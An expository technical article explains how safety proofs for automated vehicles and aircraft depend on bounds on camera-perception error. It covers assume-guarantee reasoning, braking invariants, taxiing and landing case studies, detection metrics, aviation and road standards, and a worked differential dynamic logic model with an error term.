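# Safety specifications for camera-based perception and their use in formal control proofs

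## What a safety proof for a controller assumes about the camera

Camera-based perception is the part of a car, aircraft, drone or robot that turns images into numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle or the vehicle's position in its lane. Current systems usually do this with a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument, normally checked by a computer, that a machine under automatic control never enters an unsafe state. Engineers have such proofs for braking, steering and collision avoidance, but the proofs are about positions, speeds and distances, while a camera produces pixels. A safety specification for perception states how accurate the vision system must be for the proof to hold for the real machine.

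*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) models such a machine as a loop of four steps. The true state s contains the values of the physical quantities in the proof. The conditions e contain everything else that affects the picture, such as sunlight, rain, worn paint, a smear on the lens, or the colour of a pedestrian's coat.

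- The camera produces an image, o = g(s, e).
- The vision system computes an estimated state from the image, ŝ = h(o).
- The controller computes a command from the estimate, u = π(ŝ).
- The machine moves to its next state, f(s, u), and the loop starts again.

The command depends on ŝ, but the motion depends on s. The difference between ŝ and s is the perception error, which includes obstacles that the vision system misses or falsely detects. Of the four functions, h and π are software, while g and f are physical, and a proof that covers g and f needs a mathematical model of each.

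### A car and an obstacle

Take a car that drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its true state consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. A safety property is a statement about the true state that must hold at every moment; here it is d > 0.

That property is too weak to carry a proof by itself, since a car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second satisfies it and is about to violate it. The proof needs an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. With brakes that deliver a deceleration b, the car needs v²/2b metres to stop, so the natural candidate is the set of states where d > v²/2b. While the car brakes, d and v²/2b shrink at exactly the same rate, which keeps the margin between them constant, and the car stops short of the obstacle. If the controller decides only every ε seconds, and the car can accelerate by at most A,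 then the controller may hold off braking only when

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The last term covers one cycle at full acceleration and the longer stop that follows. At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the stopping distance is 25 metres and the threshold is about 27.5 metres. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves rules of this form for robots on curved paths among moving obstacles. The proofs use KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software decisions and continuous motion interact.

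Another way to reach the same conclusion is to use the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to from given starting states. Suppose the car starts between 60 and 62 metres from the obstacle at 19 to 20 m/s. After a tenth of a second, whatever the controller did, the distance is between 57.99 and 60.14 metres and the speed is between 18.2 and 20.2 m/s. This box is an over-approximation, because it includes some combinations that no real run produces, such as the greatest distance with the highest speed. The error is on the safe side, because if a chain of such boxes never touches d ≤ 0, no real run does either during the time the chain covers. Unlike an invariant, the chain guarantees nothing after it ends.

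Ground truth is the true state as a simulator, a reference instrument or a human labeller records it. For the car, a laser rangefinder could supply d. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds up to 20 m/s. The restriction to dry roads concerns mainly f, since a wet road lowers b, and the restriction to daylight concerns g. A controller proof by itself gives a reason only for restrictions that concern f.

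### Where classical proofs stop

The braking rule uses the true values of d and v, which the controller does not have. Suppose the obstacle is 26 metres away and the vision system reports 40. The controller accelerates for one more cycle. The car is then 24 metres from the obstacle and needs 25.5 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s even with full braking. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the controller has access to the true state s, and this controller had only the estimate ŝ.

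Much of the best-known work on verified controllers starts from the true state in this way. Researchers proved safety properties of a neural-network version of ACAS-Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but that network's inputs are high-level facts such as the position of an intruding aircraft. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that this bypasses perception altogether, because the aircraft gets those facts from its sensors and from communication with ground operators. Even a camera-based controller may receive part of the true state directly. In a benchmark that Peper and colleagues use, a car has to climb out of a valley. A vision network estimates the car's position, but the controller is given its exact velocity.

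Other proofs allow some noise. Mitsch and colleagues let the robot's measured position differ from its true position by up to a bound Δp, and add Δp to the required distance. In the car example, an allowance of 3 metres raises the threshold from 27.5 to 30.5. The theorem holds for every Δp, so it cannot be used to determine which value is right. They take Δp from the sensor's specification, such as the stated error of a GPS receiver, or from experiments, and they acknowledge that a proof, like a simulation, cannot show that its model is realistic. Someone has to produce this bound for a vision network, and some researchers have simply chosen one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites an analysis of vision-based controllers that relies on a hand-picked noise bound, and rejects it as a basis for formal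 guarantees.

The survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of computer-controlled machines. Only 8.5% of the labels attached to those assumptions were for sensing and perception, against 53.8% for modelling. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. The 8.5% partly reflects labelling, since some papers include perception in a more general model of the system. When they do, nobody tests the perception assumptions separately.

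### Why the proof does not extend to the image

The direct remedy would be to prove d > 0 for the whole loop, including g and h. This raises three separate difficulties, and a method can remove one without removing the others.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) sets out the bounds that a reachable-set calculation needs at each step: first on the images that the current states can produce, then on the commands that the controller can compute from those images, then on the states that follow. An engineer can use the controller's program to bound the commands and the laws of motion to bound the next states, but nobody has an equation for the images. They come from a real camera in the real world, where "26 metres at 20 m/s" corresponds to a different picture for every value of e. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh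 and Sastry doubt that anyone could even list the relevant variables for a car in city traffic at rush hour. Allowing every possible array of pixels doesn't help, because a photograph of an empty road would then count as a possible view of an obstacle at 26 metres, and no useful controller could be proved safe.

Another problem is that no formula over pixels defines "pedestrian" or "lane". Even with a complete list of possible images, a verifier would need to know the right answer for each one. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls writing one "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs runs into what *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive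 Software* (2018) identifies as a grounding problem, because each part is as hard to specify in pixels as the whole. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that the effort would be circular, because a formula that located every pedestrian in an image without mistakes would already be the detector the engineers were trying to build.

Measurement looks like the way out. One can record images together with ground truth and see how large the errors are. The trouble is that errors measured in one set of conditions need not hold in another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars in the United States, drove three models at 25 mph towards a crossing pedestrian dummy in the dark and changed only its clothes and the street lighting. The results, in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), include these average reductions in speed,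 all with low beams:

| Car | Light on the crossing | Black clothing | Black clothing with reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% |

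Strips that make a person stand out to human drivers cut the Mazda's figure from 84% to zero. More light helped the Honda when the dummy wore black but hurt it when the dummy wore white, so testing only the darkest and brightest cases does not establish that the rest lie in between. The Honda had also earned the second-best grade, "advanced", in the regular IIHS night test, where the dummy always wears a black shirt and blue trousers. These results show that good performance in one condition may not hold in another, although the Subaru shows that such variation is not inevitable. Because IIHS measured braking and not perception error, the figures do not isolate the fault.

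The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating the same problem in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the system does not detect, or does not warn the driver of, glare and airborne obscurants in which its performance "degrades significantly". In other crashes found during the review, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has not reached a final conclusion. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum detection distance, the maximum classification distance and the accuracy of relative velocity, each in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. In the notation above, NHTSA is asking for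 the size of ŝ − s as a function of e.

### Splitting the argument in two

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle rather than the object recogniser, for instance that the vehicle keeps a minimum distance from any object. This property can be stated without reference to pixels or a network. Computer scientists have a standard way to work back from such a property to the system's components, called assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove one component correct on an assumption about another, then show separately that the other component satisfies the assumption.

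R(s, ŝ) denotes a requirement that links the true state s to the estimated state ŝ, and I denotes an invariant that contains no unsafe state. The argument has two parts.

- Controller: for every s in I and every ŝ that satisfies R(s, ŝ), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) is again in I.
- Perception: for every s in I and every e in the operational design domain, the estimate ŝ = h(g(s, e)) satisfies R(s, ŝ).

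If the system starts in I, the perception half gives an acceptable first estimate, the controller half then keeps the next state in I, and the same two steps repeat for as long as the conditions stay inside the domain. For the car, R could be d̂ ≤ d + 3, where d̂ is the reported distance, so the vision system never overstates the distance by more than 3 metres. (The term with ε in the braking rule accounts for the motion between two images.) The requirement is one-sided because only overestimates threaten d > 0. A missed obstacle violates R because it amounts to an infinite d̂. If the vision system reports an obstacle that isn't there, R still holds and the car brakes unnecessarily, which is safe with respect to d > 0 but may be less safe for the driver behind.

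The controller half contains no images, so decades of control theory and verification apply to it unchanged. The split also removes the need to define "pedestrian", because R compares numbers and ground truth supplies the correct ones. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane detector, for which it is unrealistic to specify lane markings by the colour density of pixels but easy to require an accurate distance to the centre of the lane. The other two difficulties remain in the perception half, in g and in the words "every e". Mitra and colleagues call this half conformance and warn that tools for verifying neural networks cannot settle it alone. These tools relate a network's output to its input, but R relates the output to s, which is not an input to the network.

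It is over the perception half that methods differ. The evidence may be error statistics from images with known ground truth, a proof about the network over a defined set of images, an analysis of the whole loop with a model in place of the camera, or a check during operation that the assumptions still hold. The survey by Mitra and colleagues sorts the work by what stands in for the camera and the network:

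| Stand-in for camera and network | Form of the result | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each estimate for each true state, from test data | Probability of a violation, in one case with confidence intervals | Aircraft taxiing, car and pedestrian |
| Relation between true and estimated state, fitted to data (a perception contract) | Safe or not, given the relation | Lane keeping, landing, formation flight |
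| Any estimate at all, from which an algorithm derives the weakest sufficient assumption | Safe or not, given the assumption | Aircraft taxiing |
| Geometric model of camera and scene | Safe or not, in the modelled scene | Drone, landing |
| Neural network that generates images from states | Safe or not, for the images it can generate | Aircraft taxiing |
| Simulator with a formal description of the scenarios | Statistical estimate, or a monitor for use in operation | Driving, taxiing, drones, indoor robots |

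Some controllers fit only part of this map. An end-to-end controller computes the command directly from the image, so there is no state estimate ŝ to compare with the true state s. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) therefore replaces the camera with a learned model and analyses the closed loop. Even when the perception and control halves both exist, they often come from different tools, and combining them into one theorem takes additional work.

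A plain "safe" in the middle column is not necessarily a stronger guarantee than a probability. When an image generator stands in for the camera, the proof covers a real image only if the generator can produce it. Stand-ins built from recorded data have a similar limit, and Mitra and colleagues regard the resulting assurances as valid only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain. Before relying on a guarantee in a new environment, Peper and colleagues therefore collect fresh data there and compute the probability that the old model still fits.

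## Choosing the safety property and the quantities the camera must report

The requirement R(s, ŝ) can only constrain quantities that belong to the true state s, and the safety property determines which quantities those are. An aircraft that has to stay on a taxiway needs different numbers from its camera than a car that has to stop for a child. Four tasks recur in the research:

| Task | Safety property | What the camera must supply | Errors that matter most | Conditions to state |
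|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | The aircraft stays on the pavement | Offset from the centreline and heading relative to it | Errors that persist in one direction | Visible markings, light, rain, crosswind |
| Lane or crop-row following | The vehicle stays between the boundaries | Offset and heading | The same, with less room | Paint or plants, speed, curvature |
| Landing | The aircraft stays inside an approach cone | Runway corners, then position and attitude | Wrong runway, misplaced corners | Distance, angles, markings, weather |
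| Obstacle and pedestrian detection | No collision | Presence, class and distance | Missed object, overstated distance, wrong class | Speed, road grip, light, state of the camera |

### Taxiways, lanes and crop rows

TaxiNet is a neural network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera on the right wing. It estimates two quantities, the cross-track error p and the heading error θ. The cross-track error is the sideways distance from the centreline to the aircraft's long axis, and the heading error is the angle between the centreline and that axis. Despite being called errors, p and θ are part of the aircraft's true state. TaxiNet's estimates of them are p̂ and θ̂.

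*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rest of the loop for a Cessna 208B taxiing at v = 5 m/s:

- p ← p + vΔt sin θ
- θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ
- φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

Here Δt is the time step, L is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and φ is the steering angle. In the last line, p̂ is in metres and both angles are in degrees. At constant speed nothing else varies, so the camera has to supply only p and θ.

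Suppose θ̂ is always 5° too high. The aircraft then settles where φ is zero, which is 0.44 × 5 / 0.74 ≈ 3 metres to one side of the centreline, and stays there. Errors of 5° that change sign from one image to the next mostly cancel out. Whether 3 metres is unsafe depends on the limit, and published limits for this task differ widely:

- 1.5 metres was Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).
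- 2 metres is the largest acceptable offset in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020).
- 8 metres is the limit that an industry partner supplied for *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses it too and adds a limit of 35° on heading, beyond which the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre.
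- 10 metres is the edge of the runway in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025).

The two larger limits describe leaving the pavement. The two smaller ones are better treated as performance targets, since an aircraft 2 metres off the line is still well inside the runway, whose edge is 10 metres from the line. A safety proof should start from the pavement edge, or it will require more camera accuracy than safety needs. It must also allow for the distance between the aircraft's axis and its wheels, because p refers to the axis.

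The controller affects which errors are dangerous. In the 2025 analysis, a controller that responded strongly to offset over-corrected when its estimate of p was wrong, and steered the aircraft off the runway. Another responded strongly to heading, and let the aircraft drift off while the estimates indicated that it was aligned. Errors also vary with position. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares the vision-based controller with an ideal one and finds that vision causes extra failures mainly near the runway's edges. The network's errors were especially large when the aircraft was on the right with a negative heading. Images from mirror-image positions differ, so testing one side gives little information about the other. An average over all positions would hide this variation, including at the edges, where the proof has the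 least room for error.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists low visibility, night, rain and crosswind as conditions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds obscured or invisible centreline markings, a cause that weather categories don't capture.

A car in its lane needs the same two variables but has less room. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, and at 20 m/s a heading that is off by 1° uses up 0.35 metres of that every second. On a bend the controller also needs the lane's curvature, or its position some distance ahead. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades a lane detector on its range as well as on its average sideways deviation, which it compares with a threshold derived from the widths of the lane and the vehicle. If the detected lane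 strays into oncoming traffic, the grade also depends on the speed of a possible head-on collision, so an error towards the oncoming lane counts as worse than an equal error towards the verge.

A field robot that follows crop rows has the same geometry on a smaller scale. A wheel 0.3 metres wide between rows 0.75 metres apart has about 0.22 metres of clearance on each side. The boundaries are plants, which grow, die and get hidden by weeds, so the stated conditions have to include growth stage and weed cover.

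### Landing

For landing, the camera's direct output needs more processing to yield the quantities in the proof. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset and benchmark for vision-based landing, describes three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second program finds the runway's corners and edges inside the box, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's pose (its position and attitude). The controller uses only the pose, so the proof does too.

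A suitable safety property for the approach is that the aircraft stays inside a cone. The cone in *LARD 2.0* allows 3° to either side of the runway's axis, which is about 314 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres but only 15 metres at 280. The distance error caused by a misplaced pixel also shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. In the dataset's images, which are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, a 45-metre runway is fewer than seven pixels wide at 6,000 metres. A program that judged distance from that width alone would be wrong by roughly a kilometre if it misplaced one edge by one pixel. At 280 metres, the same mistake would produce an error of about 2 metres. A single error bound for the whole approach would therefore be too strict at the start or too loose at the end.

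Choosing the wrong runway is a different kind of error from miscalculating the pose, because a system that locks on to a parallel runway can still compute an accurate pose relative to it. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, while the first version of the dataset covered only airports with a single runway.

### Obstacles and pedestrians

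*Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, starts from the property that a simulated car on a highway never hits a car in front, and derives two requirements on perception. The reported position of each other car must be accurate to within 2 metres along the road, and a car that is ahead must be reported as ahead. The second requirement is necessary because a 2-metre error at close range could make a car that is ahead appear to be behind, where the controller would ignore it.

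For pedestrians, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, adapt an earlier requirement: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. A proof would need "correct" to be defined by a tolerance in metres. Whether 50 metres is enough also depends on the road surface. Under the braking rule from the car example, a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking about 27.5 metres away on a dry road. If rain halves its deceleration to 4 m/s², that distance rises to 53 metres, so a detector that first reports the pedestrian at 50 metres meets the requirement but reports too late.

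An object's class matters because it determines how the object may move. A pedestrian can immediately turn in any direction, so Gamerdinger and colleagues treat every pedestrian within about four seconds' walk of the car, or 5 to 6 metres, as fully critical. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a fatal crash in which a self-driving car classified a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time.

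### Why average precision is a poor requirement

Benchmarks usually score detectors by average precision. The calculation first compares each detected box D with the true box G by dividing the area of their overlap by the area of their union, |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|. A detection counts as correct if this ratio reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5 or 0.7. Precision P is the fraction of detections that are correct, and recall R is the fraction of real objects that the detector finds. A more permissive detector finds more objects but also reports more false ones, and average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, AP = ∫ P(R) dR. Mean average precision averages AP over object classes.

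This formula does not include speed, distance or direction of travel. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. The threshold is also a poor substitute for an error bound. At a threshold of 0.5, a correctly sized box around a 4.5-metre car, seen from above, can be 1.5 metres too far away and still count as fully correct, but at 1.6 metres it counts as a miss.

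Kaul and colleagues propose to weight each error by the braking it would cause. If the car closes on an object at speed Δv from a distance D, and takes a time t to react, then avoiding a collision requires a deceleration of

a = Δv² / (2(D − Δv·t)).

This version assumes that the object moves at constant speed; a version for missed objects also allows for acceleration. The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the largest a while the system misses an object. The False Speed Reduction (FSR) applies to phantoms, objects that the system reports but that do not exist. It is the average a multiplied by the phantom's duration. With t = 0.3 s, a car at 10 m/s that misses a stationary vehicle must decelerate at 7.1 m/s² if the vehicle is 10 metres away and at 1.1 m/s² if it is 50 metres away.

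They tested three systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The results for cars count each object once, however long the error lasts, and call a miss critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s²:

| System | Recall | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 0.70 | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 0.67 | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
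| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 0.60 | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint reported more phantom objects than AB3DMOT, but each would have caused less braking on average, so total unnecessary braking would have been a third lower. BEVFusion would have caused almost no unnecessary braking, but it had more critical misses than either of the others. Part of that difference may come from using the same confidence threshold for all three systems. None of the three works from cameras alone.

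The metric also overcounts critical misses. The filter that selects possible collisions doesn't account for lanes, and about 90% of the critical misses were off the car's path, with median sideways distances above 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metric for finding failures worth studying, but advise against using it for safety certification.

MDR still relates more directly to a proof than average precision does. For a stationary object and no reaction time, requiring a < b gives D > v²/2b, the invariant from the car example. A miss on the car's path with an MDR above b therefore lasted until braking alone could no longer prevent a collision. Totals lose this information because a system can lower its total while keeping one fatal miss.

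Volk and colleagues instead combine accuracy, detection time and the severity of a possible collision into one score from 0 to 1. In one recorded street scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false detections, so its precision was 100%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist in the car's path. Such a score can rank detectors, but it cannot bound any variable in a controller proof.

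### What standards and regulators ask for

The road-vehicle standards ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 leave numerical limits, such as the permitted error in a reported distance, to the manufacturer. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function as designed cannot handle a situation, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in reflective clothing. Manufacturers have to search for conditions that trigger such failures and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and support them with evidence about data and testing.

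EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is more specific about metrics. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), it asks applicants to list the ways the learned component can fail and to choose metrics that conservatively estimate how often each failure occurs. Average precision alone would not do that, since it combines misses and phantoms into one number. Applicants must also detect and handle inputs outside the operational design domain. EASA acknowledges that the statistical bounds it suggests concern average errors, whereas a controller proof requires R to hold at every step. For now, it accepts no learned components at the two highest levels of criticality, which excludes a network if a landing depends on its output alone.

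The aviation documents are still changing. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which extends it to operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August 2026. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in rulemaking notice NPA 2025-07. In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

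SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 as the expected date for the supporting information. So far the committee has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. According to SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance.

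### Writing down the operating conditions

EASA requires an operational design domain, but as Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, notes, it gives developers no format or method for writing one. *LARD 2.0* is a useful model because most of its domain consists of numerical ranges that a program can check. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3° of the axis, and between 1.8° and 5.2° above a reference point on the runway. Its pitch is between −15° and +5°. The limits on yaw and roll tighten as it approaches:

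| Distance to threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±24° | ±30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±24° | ±15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±18.5° | ±10° |

The runway must also have "piano" markings (the stripes at its threshold), and the weather must be clear. Bougacha and colleagues drew random poses from these ranges for runways at 260 airports and rendered them with five image sources, producing about 110,000 images.

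A sharp boundary complicates scoring because a runway just outside the ranges looks almost the same as one just inside. The dataset therefore has an "extended" category for values up to twice the limits. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain scored a mean average precision of 0.70 on them. A second detector, trained on both categories, scored 0.63, mostly because the benchmark counted its correct detections of extended runways as false alarms. When both categories counted as valid targets, the first detector scored 0.65 and the second 0.69. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether reporting a real runway from slightly outside the cone is an error.

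The ranges also leave out textures and lighting, which the domain describes only as "clear weather". Differences in these caused a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane to do poorly on images from the other four sources, although it did well on X-Plane images and all the poses came from the same domain.

Shahbeigi and colleagues address one such gap, the state of the camera itself, with a method called situation coverage. They list 22 factors in five groups, such as lens scratches, misalignment, low light and windshield distortion, and give each factor two or three states. Every feasible combination within a group becomes a row in a grid, and the detector must find the pedestrian under the conditions in each row. The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. The total is manageable because no row combines factors from different groups, such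 as a scratched lens and low light. Combining all five grids would give about 80 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work and have not yet tested a detector against the grids.

### Missing variables and unlisted objects

A specification can be precise and still omit a variable that the proof needs. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, point out that TaxiNet reports the offset from the centreline but not the aircraft's position on the airport. The offset is enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the pavement, but proving that it stops at a hold-short line requires the distance to that line. A hold-short line is the marking before a runway that an aircraft must not cross without permission.

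Their own system estimates the full position by matching the camera's view to an airport map. On 60 simulated trajectories, its median error was 0.07 metres across the direction of travel and 1.95 metres along it, so the added variable, position along the direction of travel, needs a separate and much larger error allowance. The system also takes heading and velocity from other instruments, and a proof would have to include their errors.

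Goyal and colleagues' highway model has a similar gap. Its controller receives the car's own position and speed from the simulator's ground truth, which no real car has. Engineers can find such gaps by listing every variable in the proof alongside the output or instrument that supplies it in the real machine.

Unlisted objects are harder to notice. The same highway model contains only two other cars, so "no crash" does not cover pedestrians or a third car. Test data may not reveal the omission, because labellers draw boxes only around objects whose classes are on their list. If "ladder" is not on the list, the ground truth omits any ladder on the road, and a detector that ignores it loses no recall. One remedy is to write the requirement for anything that occupies the space ahead, whatever its class. The other is to state the exclusion, as *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*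 does when it treats obstacles on the runway as a separate property. Excluding obstacles is realistic on a runway that staff inspect, but much less so on a public road.

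## Proving the controller safe with an allowance for perception error

Every variable in the proof needs a source, and the proof must hold even when that source gives a wrong value. The three main methods are to prove a theorem about a model of the whole control loop, to filter each command while the machine runs, and to compute every state the machine could reach. All three take a bound on the perception error as an input, and that bound must be derived from data in a separate step.

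### Differential dynamic logic

Engineers write statements for the proof checker KeYmaera X in a formal language called differential dynamic logic. These statements are about small programs, and Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds these programs from a few parts:

- x := e gives the variable x the value e.
- ?Q ends the run if the condition Q is false, so only runs in which Q holds continue.
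- α ∪ β runs either α or β, α; β runs α and then β, and α* repeats α any number of times, including none.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} lets x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time, provided that Q stays true.

The expression [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α. The standard safety statement is

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

This formula means that if init is true at the start, safe is true after any number of cycles in which the controller acts and the machine then moves. Here init describes the starting states, ctrl the controller's decision and plant the physical motion. The motion may stop after any length of time, so safe must be true at every moment within a cycle as well as at its end. The program ctrl normally describes everything a controller is allowed to do, so one proof covers every controller that stays within those limits. This includes a neural network, provided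 someone shows that it stays within them.

To prove the statement, one looks for an invariant J and shows three things:

- init → J (the machine starts inside the invariant)
- J → safe (no state in the invariant is unsafe)
- J → [ctrl; plant] J (a cycle that starts in the invariant stays in it)

Platzer lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications of KeYmaera X. A person often has to find the invariant J. Mitsch and colleagues supplied the crucial invariants for their robots by hand, and the prover carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

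The prover also exposes hidden assumptions. Platzer's example is a bouncing ball that starts at height H and should never rise above H. The formula for this claim is false because it allows the ball to start with an upward speed or gain speed at each bounce. The proof succeeds only after someone adds conditions that rule these out. A bound on the perception error is another such condition.

### The braking rule with an error term

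The braking rule for the car and the stationary obstacle assumed full acceleration until the next decision. To let the controller choose any acceleration a for the next T seconds, the rule has to ensure that the car can still stop afterwards with braking B. From speed v, the car covers vT + aT²/2 in that time and reaches the speed v + aT. Stopping then takes another (v + aT)²/2B. With the obstacle at distance d, the choice is therefore safe if

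d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B.

Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives

2Bd > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

The controller knows only the reported distance d̂. If the camera overstates the distance by at most ε, then d is at least d̂ − ε, and the controller can test

2B(d̂ − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

(In the earlier version of this rule, ε was the time between decisions. From here on, T is that time and ε is the bound on the perception error.)

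The parts of the safety statement are then:

- init: 2Bd > v², with v ≥ 0 and A, B, T and ε positive
- ctrl: d̂ := *; ?(d̂ ≤ d + ε); then either a := −B, or a := * followed by ?(0 ≤ a ≤ A and the test above)
- plant: {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}, with the clock t starting from 0 in each cycle
- safe: d > 0

The command d̂ := * gives d̂ any value, and the condition after it discards values that overstate the distance by more than ε. The proof covers every pattern of errors within the bound, including errors that change abruptly from one image to the next. The invariant is 2Bd > v² with v ≥ 0. Full braking preserves it regardless of the camera's estimate. If the controller chooses another acceleration, the test ensures that the true distance is large enough for the whole cycle, so the invariant holds when the cycle ends.

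*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this example with inconsistent signs. In that model, the car starts beyond the obstacle and drives away from it, so the formula is true whatever the controller does. A theorem prover would accept the formula because it cannot check whether the model describes the car. The paper's version also applies the test to gentle braking, with a between −B and 0. The car may then stop before T seconds are up, and the test can require too little distance because it assumes the car moves for the whole cycle. The model above avoids this problem by allowing only full braking or a ≥ 0.

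With v = 20 m/s, B = 6 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 400 + 8 × 4.02 = 432.16, so the true distance must exceed 432.16/12, or about 36.0 metres. If the reported distance can be wrong by up to 2 metres, it must exceed about 38.0 metres.

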